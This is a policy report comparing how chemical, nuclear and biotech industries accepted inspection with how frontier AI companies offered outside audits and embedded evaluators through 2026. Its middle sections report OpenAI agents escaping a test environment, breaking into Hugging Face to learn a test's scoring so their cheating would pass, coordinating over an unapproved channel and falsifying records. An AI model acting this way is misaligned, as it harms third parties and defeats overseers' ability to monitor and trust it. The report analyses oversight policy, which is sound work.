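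One possible reason is that no scandal had linked drug companies to germ warfare, so a drug company could criticize the protocol with much less embarrassment than a chemical company would have faced for opposing a ban on poison gas. PhRMA listed reputation among its reasons against inspection, perhaps because a visit from weapons inspectors could make a vaccine maker look guilty. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001 did not damage the industry's reputation either, since no drug company was responsible for them. That November, *Biowarfare protocol threatens U.S. industry* (2001), in the trade publication BioCentury, still described the protocol as a threat to the industry.

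The drug companies' secrets were also probably worth more. Woollett's *Biological Weapons Convention* cites a 1999 bill in Congress which said that one strain of bacteria could represent much of a company's investment, and that losing it during an inspection could cost billions. A strain is especially hard to protect because someone who took a few cells might be able to grow the organism that makes the product. Companies also became warier of international inspection because the State Department poorly handled a 1994 visit to a Pfizer plant in Indiana. Russian officials made the visit under an agreement with the United States and Britain.

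But companies with valuable secrets can still accept inspection. Drug companies already let the US Food and Drug Administration inspect their factories, because otherwise they could not sell their products in the United States. Admitting the protocol's inspectors, who would have come from many countries, would have brought the companies no comparable benefit.

The protocol also lacked the chemical treaty's trade penalties. This may explain why drug companies didn't lobby for it in 2001. It explains less about their attitude in the 1990s, because chemical companies had started working for their treaty before those penalties mattered.

 

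Companies' expectations of their government probably mattered more. Washington had proposed the chemical inspections itself, so chemical companies had good reason to prepare for them. The Pentagon, however, wanted limits on biological inspections, so drug companies could reasonably hope to avoid them. They largely did, and the Biological Weapons Convention still lacks robust ways to check compliance, according to NTI's *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience R&D* (2025).

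### Three industries compared

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Drugs and biotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged name | Napalm, Agent Orange, Bhopal | Three Mile Island | No scandal involving weapons |
| Cost of staying out | Lost exports and less say over the treaty | Loss of insurance, pressure from the regulator | Very little |
| Secrets at risk | Valuable, but the treaty protected them | Few | Very valuable and hard to protect |
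| US government's position | Proposed inspections | Called for self-policing as well as regulation | Rejected the protocol |
| What companies accepted | Treaty inspection, and later outside audits | Peer inspection with secret results | No inspection under the convention |

Companies in both industries that accepted inspection had damaged reputations, but they also had something specific to lose by refusing, a way to keep their secrets from competitors, and a government that wanted some kind of checking. The chemical industry's slow move to outside audits after Bhopal suggests that a bad reputation is not enough without these other conditions. INPO's history suggests that the penalty for refusing can come from an insurer as well as from a treaty or foreign trade.

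Three cases are too few to prove much of this. Four conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 16 ways, but only two of those combinations appear here. Chemicals and nuclear power had all four conditions, while drugs and biotechnology had none, so any one condition could have made the difference by itself. The industries also accepted very different things, and researchers may have studied INPO so much because it seemed to work. A better test would be an industry with a damaged reputation and valuable secrets, where companies could still refuse inspection without losing much.

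## 2023 to June 2026: what AI companies offered before a major incident

Until July 2026, frontier AI companies had valuable secrets and could refuse inspection with few consequences, and no accident on the scale of Bhopal or Three Mile Island had damaged their reputations. The outside checking they accepted then is therefore a rough baseline for judging later offers. They promised a lot, mostly in vague terms, and let a few outsiders test their models, usually without showing them how the models worked.

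### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and to reward outsiders who reported flaws.

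The other four commitments were grouped under public trust. Companies would label AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. None of these four required outside checks. The companies planned to earn trust mainly by telling the public about themselves, much as chemical companies had done with plant tours. They said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, so officially the promises were not a way to avoid regulation.

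The White House set up no way to monitor the promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the promises, using evidence from the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because both had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

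A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but not to publish what else they did, and details about security could help thieves. The commitments were also so vague that two researchers scoring the companies separately at first agreed on only about three-quarters of the answers. High scores are hard to interpret too, since a company might have done the same things without promising to. Wang and colleagues had no equivalent of the toxic release reports that let King and Lenox compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care.

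### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, made further promises to the British and South Korean governments. Before the next summit, in France in February 2025, each would publish a framework for managing severe risks and specify in it which risks it considered intolerable. In the extreme, a company would not develop or release a model that it could not make safe enough.

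The companies promised much less about involving outsiders. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, they agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders took part in assessing their risks and their compliance. A company could keep this promise by explaining that no outsiders took part. It could also withhold information from the public if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets and bring too little benefit in return, though it was still supposed to share more detail with its home government "as appropriate".

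The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the 16 companies had failed to fulfill every part of the promise by the deadline. It gave none of them a grade above B-, and its program manager warned against companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they didn't keep. Some caught up later, and by December 2025 ten of the original 16 had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower, and the other four, including Zhipu and the French company Mistral, had not published a framework.

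Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 percent. The criteria are demanding, and people at SaferAI both designed them and did the scoring. But a company that matched the best promise any of the 12 had made on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could have promised far more.

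G42 made the strongest promise about outside audits. It said outsiders would check every year whether it was following its framework. Anthropic promised an outside review roughly once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. OpenAI promised outside audits of its security, and outside tests of its safeguards if it thought them necessary. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI said little more than that they might involve outside experts. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies behind the frontier may feel less pressure to carry out what they write, which would make it easier for a company like G42 to write an ambitious document.

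None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. So the companies kept the same control over these evaluations that chemical manufacturers had over their optional reviews in the 1990s.

Some companies also weakened their promises. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" show vetted outside testers unredacted versions of its publications, and gave no clear reason for the change. Google DeepMind had said it would update its safety arguments as new evidence came in, but later said only that it might. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Such a law gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make fewer of them.

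### What outsiders got to see

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the access that companies had given outside evaluators by December 2025. Most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. A few got earlier or greater access, but even they usually did black-box testing, in which an evaluator sends a model questions and reads the answers without seeing how it works. Government institutes sometimes also studied a model's written reasoning or the company's internal documents. The British and American institutes found safety problems in unreleased models, and the developers fixed them before release.

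So the testing did some good, but the institutes had no right to test without a company's agreement, and a company could refuse them as easily as it could decline to rehire a private auditor. Few evaluators of any kind looked at how a company made decisions about safety. Most tested a model once, and the company kept changing it afterward. Companies did not always name their evaluators, who depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

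A few projects were more ambitious. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Outside reviewers examined OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's systems. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first frontier AI audits, though only at the lowest of their four levels. Some of them work for METR, so they are not neutral judges of its review.

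Companies seem to have started with the least demanding kind of access, black-box testing. It reveals hardly anything that a paying customer couldn't find out, and it takes little of the engineers' time. Because it reveals so little, it is a poor way to find out what a company would rather hide. Chemical companies could not offer such limited access when they accepted treaty inspection, because inspectors could learn very little about a plant without going inside.

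### Four levels of audit

The audits that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 would go much deeper than this. They define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous examination by outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information, who verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The auditors should examine the whole company, because a test of one safe product can miss a riskier model that only the staff use, or poorly protected model weights.

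| Level | Length | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box tests of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Gaps between written policy and practice, any deliberate concealment | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Partial access to the insides of several systems, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample, secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
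| 3. High | Several years | Full access to models, staff and records, with continuous monitoring | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, checks of computer hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Perhaps late 2027 |

The last two dates assumed that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level as a minimum for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. One simple way to approach the higher levels is to place auditors inside a company and give them about the same access as its employees. American regulators already do this at nuclear plants and the largest banks.

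Brundage and colleagues describe the fourth level as "treaty-grade" and think it might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Verification at this level would be far more intrusive than the chemical treaty's short, infrequent visits. AI may need closer monitoring because violations can be quick and small. An employee could switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out on a USB stick.

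Brundage and colleagues write that companies would have their own reasons to want audits. An audit can catch a flaw before it causes an expensive incident. It can also reassure businesses and government agencies that hesitate to use AI, help a company win contracts and get insurance, and give it evidence in court that it took reasonable care. In early 2026 much of this was still a forecast. Brundage and colleagues were still urging governments to make audits a condition of buying AI for uses such as health and defense, whereas Ford and General Motors had already demanded certificates from their suppliers in 1999.

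Cost alone probably doesn't explain why companies had so few audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. If a disaster cost each firm $2 billion, as in the invented example at the start of this report, a $1 million audit would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a disaster by 0.05 percentage points, and a $5 million audit would need to cut it by 0.25 points. Companies may have doubted that audits would reduce the risk even that much. They may also have worried about their secrets, delays, or what the auditors would find, and qualified auditors were scarce.

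Brundage and colleagues don't expect self-interest to be enough either. Some developers have few outside customers to reassure, and others may gain in the short run by cutting corners. Because of this free-rider problem, Brundage and colleagues want audits across the whole industry and see a role for regulation.

### A smaller club than the chemical association

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, in July 2023, the same month as the first White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is frontier AI companies' closest equivalent to the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), but its requirements are different. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a proven commitment to safety, and is willing to contribute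 to the Forum's work. It must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models carry risks.

The Frontier Model Forum concentrates on threats to public safety and security, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, according to *Our mission*. It publishes technical guidance and is a channel for sharing information. Anthropic, for example, promised in its framework to tell groups such as the Forum about worrying AI abilities related to weapons.

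The CMA formally required more of its members than the Forum does. They had to follow Responsible Care's codes, and the association could expel those that didn't, though it never did. The Forum does not seem to have published a procedure for disciplining members or to have expelled any. It relies instead on choosing its members carefully. That may keep out laggards who want to join for the respectability, but it also leaves the Forum unable to discipline those companies. The CMA's members accounted for nearly all American chemical production, whereas the Forum had only six members at the end of 2024, and they did not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

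Those six members were also the six highest scorers in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, averaging 74 percent against 41 percent for the other ten companies. The Forum picks members partly for their commitment to safety, and the scores measure what a company discloses, not how safe its models are. The gap therefore doesn't show that the Forum made any company safer.

### Anthropic asks for compulsory testing

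In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for much tougher rules in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws such as SB 53, which require companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. Amodei gives two reasons for that earlier caution. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. It was also hard to persuade most politicians and companies to do more.

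Amodei now thinks "the risks are clearly here". His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how seriously frontier AI could threaten cybersecurity. He proposes treating frontier models somewhat like airplanes, which need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of the four areas.

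This would move AI companies from audits they commission to inspection under national law. The power to block a release also goes beyond the voluntary commitments, which let companies decide for themselves whether a model was safe enough. But the proposal was for a law covering every large developer, and the essay's section on public safety offers outsiders no new access to Anthropic in the meantime.

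One could accuse Amodei of asking for a law that suits his own company. Anthropic already had one of the better records on outside checks, so compulsory testing would probably raise its costs less than those of a rival that had done little. The company would also have more influence over a law it helped to draft, and it published its own legislative proposal along with the essay. The chemical associations made a similar move in 1991, when they proposed inspections that would also reach their foreign competitors. Donald Rumsfeld's complaint that the chemical treaty favored large companies would apply less to Amodei's plan, because its threshold would exempt small developers, though perhaps not a challenger about to catch up.

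But the power to block releases would apply first to the most capable models, some of which Anthropic makes. A company that cared only about its competitive position would be taking a considerable risk by giving the government that power, even with the limits and the safeguards against political favoritism that Amodei wants. The law could also be good even if it suited Anthropic, since a careful company and the public both gain when careless rivals have to submit to tests.

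Anthropic's own framework better shows how far it would go alone. According to Stelling and colleagues, the third version dropped the company's promises to pause unilaterally, with a long public explanation. A company that will not stop while its rivals carry on has good reason to want a law that binds them all. This fits the free-rider problem whether Anthropic's main concern is safety or market share.

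## July to September 2026: the Hugging Face incident and the offers of access

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Some of them got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems without being asked to. The incident is the nearest thing so far to a test of whether an accident changes AI companies' view of inspection. It is a mild test, because nobody was hurt and there was little economic damage. Three Mile Island is probably a closer comparison than Bhopal, since people worried mainly about what could have happened, or could happen next time.

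The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected its data, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An internal alarm went off on July 19. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21.

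According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and some login details, and copied private test material to a public page. The attack did not affect OpenAI customers' data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", locked away the model that had led the attack, delayed some training and promised to watch its models more closely.

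### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also asked two outside groups to investigate: METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They reached an agreement on July 29, eight days after OpenAI admitted its part. The terms and results appear in a report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt came from Redwood on a contract with METR.

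The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. Only two were planned, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received about 1,300 records of individual AI agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent each other. About 1,200 agents had communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators published 91 pages on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page report.

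This was full verification, and it went much deeper than the black-box testing that companies usually allowed before July. The investigators found that the agents had worked out early on how to produce the test's answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. This corrected many press accounts, which had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. OpenAI's summary also mentions the agents' interest in the scoring, but it puts more weight on their search for solutions.

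If OpenAI had held the investigators to the original two days, they would have had to trust its selection of records. It first supplied about 285, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. When the investigators returned for a third visit, it supplied a broader set of 1,196. They could then estimate that the records covered the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

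OpenAI still controlled a good deal, including the period under investigation, which it set as June 26 to July 13. Nearly everything the team reviewed dated from July 7 or later. This left out the agents' earlier misbehavior, which had begun in May, and the days after July 13, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

The agreement covered seven questions. They concerned which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. On July 28 METR had published its own ideas about what such an investigation should cover, and the agreement omitted three of those topics:

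- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behavior, and how to correct it

The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans for preventing another incident.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but it agreed in advance to let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work. It allowed them to quote the agents' reasoning directly in only 30 places, while their private report to the company had more than 100 direct quotations. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its emphasis and tone in response. They stated that, apart from the redactions they pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000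 of free access to OpenAI's models.

Critics objected that a company that sets the period, questions and redactions can take credit for an independent investigation without really undergoing one. The investigators partly concede the point. They knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders, and they say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

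On the four-grade scale at the start of this report, the investigation counts as a company-commissioned audit. It was better than most of them, because the terms were public and OpenAI gave more access when the team asked for it. Its biggest weakness was that the investigators could study what the agents had done, but the most awkward questions were about people. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using the unapproved channel and the internet in late May, and the company's monitoring missed the attack on Hugging Face for about a week. OpenAI admitted in its own report that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. But METR and Redwood, which had published their own conclusions, had no mandate to check how OpenAI's staff and monitoring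 had performed.

OpenAI's reasons for inviting METR and Redwood are unclear, but it may have had little to gain from keeping quiet. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and published its own account on July 29, the day OpenAI reached its agreement with the two organizations. In an earlier episode, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that OpenAI kept quiet about this until researchers found out. Two cases are too few to show that OpenAI is open only when somebody else holds the evidence, and its staff volunteered at a security conference in August that the trouble had begun in May.

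The three investigators had far too much material to read, a problem chemical inspectors do not have, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing. The agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the records. Cotra told Axios, for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that the team did not think the model had deceived them but could not confirm it. Greenblatt jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". More time and people would have helped, but future incidents may well produce even more material, so outside investigators will probably need AI tools they have reason to trust.

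### A resignation and a pledge

For more than seven weeks after OpenAI's admission, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised outsiders permanent access. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to leave the AI industry. The 27-year-old researcher had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. He accused both of racing to build AI that improves itself and of gambling with people's lives.

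Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, though Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a rival would go faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

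The public reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was perhaps more damaging to the company than the resignation, because a senior employee was confirming the danger. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was doing its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe and was not clearly on track to find one.

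On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on companies to slow the improvement of AI. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar inclinations could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

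Amodei added that similar but less serious incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Walter McCarthy had similarly said that nuclear operators were hostages of each other, but he feared the consequences of another operator's accident. Amodei's main point was that the same thing could go wrong in any company's models.

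His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier AI company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks and badges at its offices and could examine its training and safety procedures. They could publish their main findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices, and report any access Anthropic had refused, without its editorial control. Nolan adds that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams.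 Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

The right to publish was a change, because none of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied had promised it. Anthropic also went further than it had in June, when Amodei called for a testing law but offered no new access.

Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX, expressed support. Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, published two days later, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI would let reviewers publish freely, apart from limited redactions of sensitive or legally privileged material. He listed Google DeepMind and SpaceX among the companies whose leaders agreed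 on slowing down, but not among those that had committed to embedded evaluators. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also liked the idea of embedded evaluators, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

Agreeing with an essay is easy, and AI companies have dropped safety projects before. Ough mentions a unit that OpenAI set up in 2023 to work on controlling superintelligent AI and dissolved within a year. This time both companies followed up. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work in October. OpenAI began a program in November, but in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it well short of Altman's promise.

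The incident had also strengthened the practical case for putting evaluators inside a company. Outsiders had usually tested a model just before its release, but OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but it seems right. At Bhopal, too, the danger was in the plant, and no test of the finished pesticide would have revealed it.

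### The evaluators' conditions

The evaluators soon published terms of their own. On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and an institute led by Miles Brundage, released an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions, which the table compares with what METR and Redwood had at OpenAI that summer.

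| What the letter asks for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings | No payment, but free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI commented on emphasis and tone |
| Several organizations with different views and expertise | Three people from two organizations |
| Openness about methods, findings and terms. Redactions only for a few specified reasons and for a limited time | Public terms and methods. OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
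| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Further access depended on OpenAI's goodwill |
| The same access as senior employees who do similar work | Data that OpenAI supplied, partly on request, and conversations with its researchers |

The letter would allow redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. These categories are broad, and a company could probably withhold a good deal of embarrassing material as intellectual property, which was OpenAI's reason for limiting quotations from its agents. A time limit would at least make it harder to hide something permanently. The signatories also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to a company's board, which would help when managers are part of the problem.

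The letter's fourth condition deals with a weakness the investigators had described in their own work. Evaluators who could lose access or funding over a critical report have a reason to soften it. INPO dealt with a similar problem by keeping its reports secret, whereas the signatories want to protect evaluators so they can publish bad news.

Several signatories run organizations that might get this work, so they have an interest in making it well funded and secure. Some critics, including Bak-Coleman (2026) in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubt that these organizations are independent enough. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports doubts about their scientific methods. But the conditions would make it harder for a company to get flattering reports, whoever did the evaluating.

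Even if a company met all five conditions, it would still be accepting inspection voluntarily. The signatories write that such terms should become standard and enforceable, and that embedded evaluators should add to other kinds of outside scrutiny, not replace them. A company could end the arrangement unless a law or binding contract prevented it. Chemical companies lost that option when their governments joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

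### Why the companies made the offers

The Hugging Face incident probably changed the companies' view of their own risks by making a very large loss easier to imagine. It did not lower the cost of inspection or the value of secrets, the other factors in the simple rule at the start of this report.

Suppose a future incident did $200 billion of damage, in line with Amodei's fear, and the company responsible bore a tenth of it. An embedded team that cost $5 million a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of such an incident by 0.025 percentage points. That is a tenth of the reduction needed in the earlier example, where a disaster cost the company $2 billion. The share of the damage and the cost of the team are invented, but the calculation shows how a small incident can change a company's decision if it raises the estimate of the worst case.

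The incident alone does not seem to have been enough to bring about permanent access. It first led to a quick invitation from OpenAI to METR and Redwood, limited to six days and seven questions. Anthropic's offer of permanent access came later. This fits poorly with the idea that the company with the most damaged reputation moves first, although Anthropic also had incidents to explain. Amodei had wanted compulsory outside testing since June, so the incident cannot have given him the idea of outside checks. It more likely persuaded him that Anthropic should not wait for a law.

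The staff's warnings may explain the timing. Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned, during what Nolan calls a media storm. He may have started it earlier, since four days would be little time to write a plan covering companies, governments and China, but the resignation made it harder for him to say nothing.

Employees are an important part of an AI company's social license, because they know what goes on inside and rivals are eager to hire them. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice, and that he has noticed a similar effect with customers and the media. This is a chief executive's flattering account of his own company,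 but it gives a plausible reason why Altman would match Anthropic's pledge within hours. Dow had also learned in the 1960s that a bad reputation makes it harder to hire chemists.

The pledge did not fully answer Coxon's complaint, though. Evaluators could tell the public how well Anthropic was managing its risks, but they would not stop the race he objected to. Only the second and third steps of Amodei's plan would do that, and Anthropic could not take those steps alone.

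The prospect of legislation was probably a motive too. Politicians in Washington were discussing urgent regulation, and Ough suggests that the plan might last because it could keep legislators from regulating the companies. But legislation was uncertain, since the White House was playing down the risks and arguing that a slowdown would help China. Amodei also called on governments to require the same access at other companies, which would have been odd if Anthropic had mainly wanted to avoid a law.

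Anthropic's behavior looks more like an attempt to shape a law, and its early access for evaluators resembles the chemical industry's trial inspections. Anthropic let evaluators in before it proposed legislation. In the November essay, Amodei lists embedded evaluators among five principles for a law and presents the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration. This can produce better rules because somebody has tried them out, but the rules may also resemble what Anthropic already does.

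The pledge also had commercial attractions. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and could hope that outside checks would reassure investors and customers. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes executives in finance, health care and other industries who wanted more assurance that they could control AI before relying on it. Ford and General Motors put stronger pressure on their suppliers by refusing to buy without a certificate. The executives' wish for assurance would make the pledge more attractive but probably could not explain it by itself.

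Without minutes or memos from the companies, we can only guess how much each motive mattered. The incident was probably the main reason outside access seemed necessary, and the staff's warnings then made it urgent. The prospect of a law may have influenced the form of Anthropic's offer more than the decision to make one. OpenAI's motives are harder to judge because Altman was responding to Anthropic's pledge and would have looked less responsible if he had refused. The desire to avoid that may have been enough to persuade him.

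### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's critics instead suspected regulatory capture, in which companies steer regulation to serve themselves rather than the public. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, had repeatedly dismissed calls for regulation as regulatory capture. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued that the leading companies could preserve their lead by arranging a slowdown. Supporters of open models, which anyone can download and adapt, also feared that new rules would give the frontier companies too much power.

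Dave Karpf reached a similar conclusion to Sacks, who distrusted the push for regulation, even though Karpf wants regulation as long as AI companies aren't in charge of it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Even if Amodei is sincere, Karpf thinks he and his company already have too much power to be trusted with setting the pace.

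Amodei writes in the September essay that Anthropic has long supported regulation even though people accuse it of regulatory capture for doing so. His best reply is probably the pledge itself, because a company that only wanted to burden its competitors would have asked for a law and waited. Anthropic took on the first step alone, accepting the cost, the risk to its secrets and the chance of a damaging report, with no guarantee that any rival would do the same.

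The charge is more convincing against the second step of the plan, because limits on progress could protect whoever is ahead when the limits begin. Amodei lists as an advantage that companies could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may only mean that no company should lose out by being careful, which is the usual way to solve a free-rider problem. But an agreement that ensures this can also keep a challenger from catching up. This is one reason to let governments set such limits, as Amodei partly accepts when he says that some kinds of coordination would need their support.

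The best evidence for the critics came in October, when a draft bill from Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the draft was stronger in some ways than a bill already before Congress and weaker in others, but would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. Replacing many state laws with one federal law can save companies a lot of trouble without making anyone safer. The draft suggests that Anthropic's support for regulation depended on the terms, as the chemical industry's had, though it does not show that the company made the September pledge to save itself this trouble.

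Gavin Baker, a technology investor, thought that Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals would also be good for Anthropic's business in the long run. Both can be true, as with the chemical associations' 1991 proposal. A self-interested company can propose a good rule, but it is the wrong party to write the details or pick the inspectors. Cotra, after six days inside OpenAI, told Axios that the solution was a set of agreed rules, "enforced uniformly and fairly". A law setting such rules would take the decision about access away from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Karpf wants, but it would not satisfy Sacks.

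## October to December 2026: what became of the offers

Anthropic and OpenAI had promised in September to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. By early December Anthropic had given a team access, while OpenAI had signed agreements for a narrower trial. The White House, California's legislature and members of Congress had proposed their own arrangements for checking AI companies, and people had begun to argue about who was independent enough to do the checking.

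### Anthropic lets METR in

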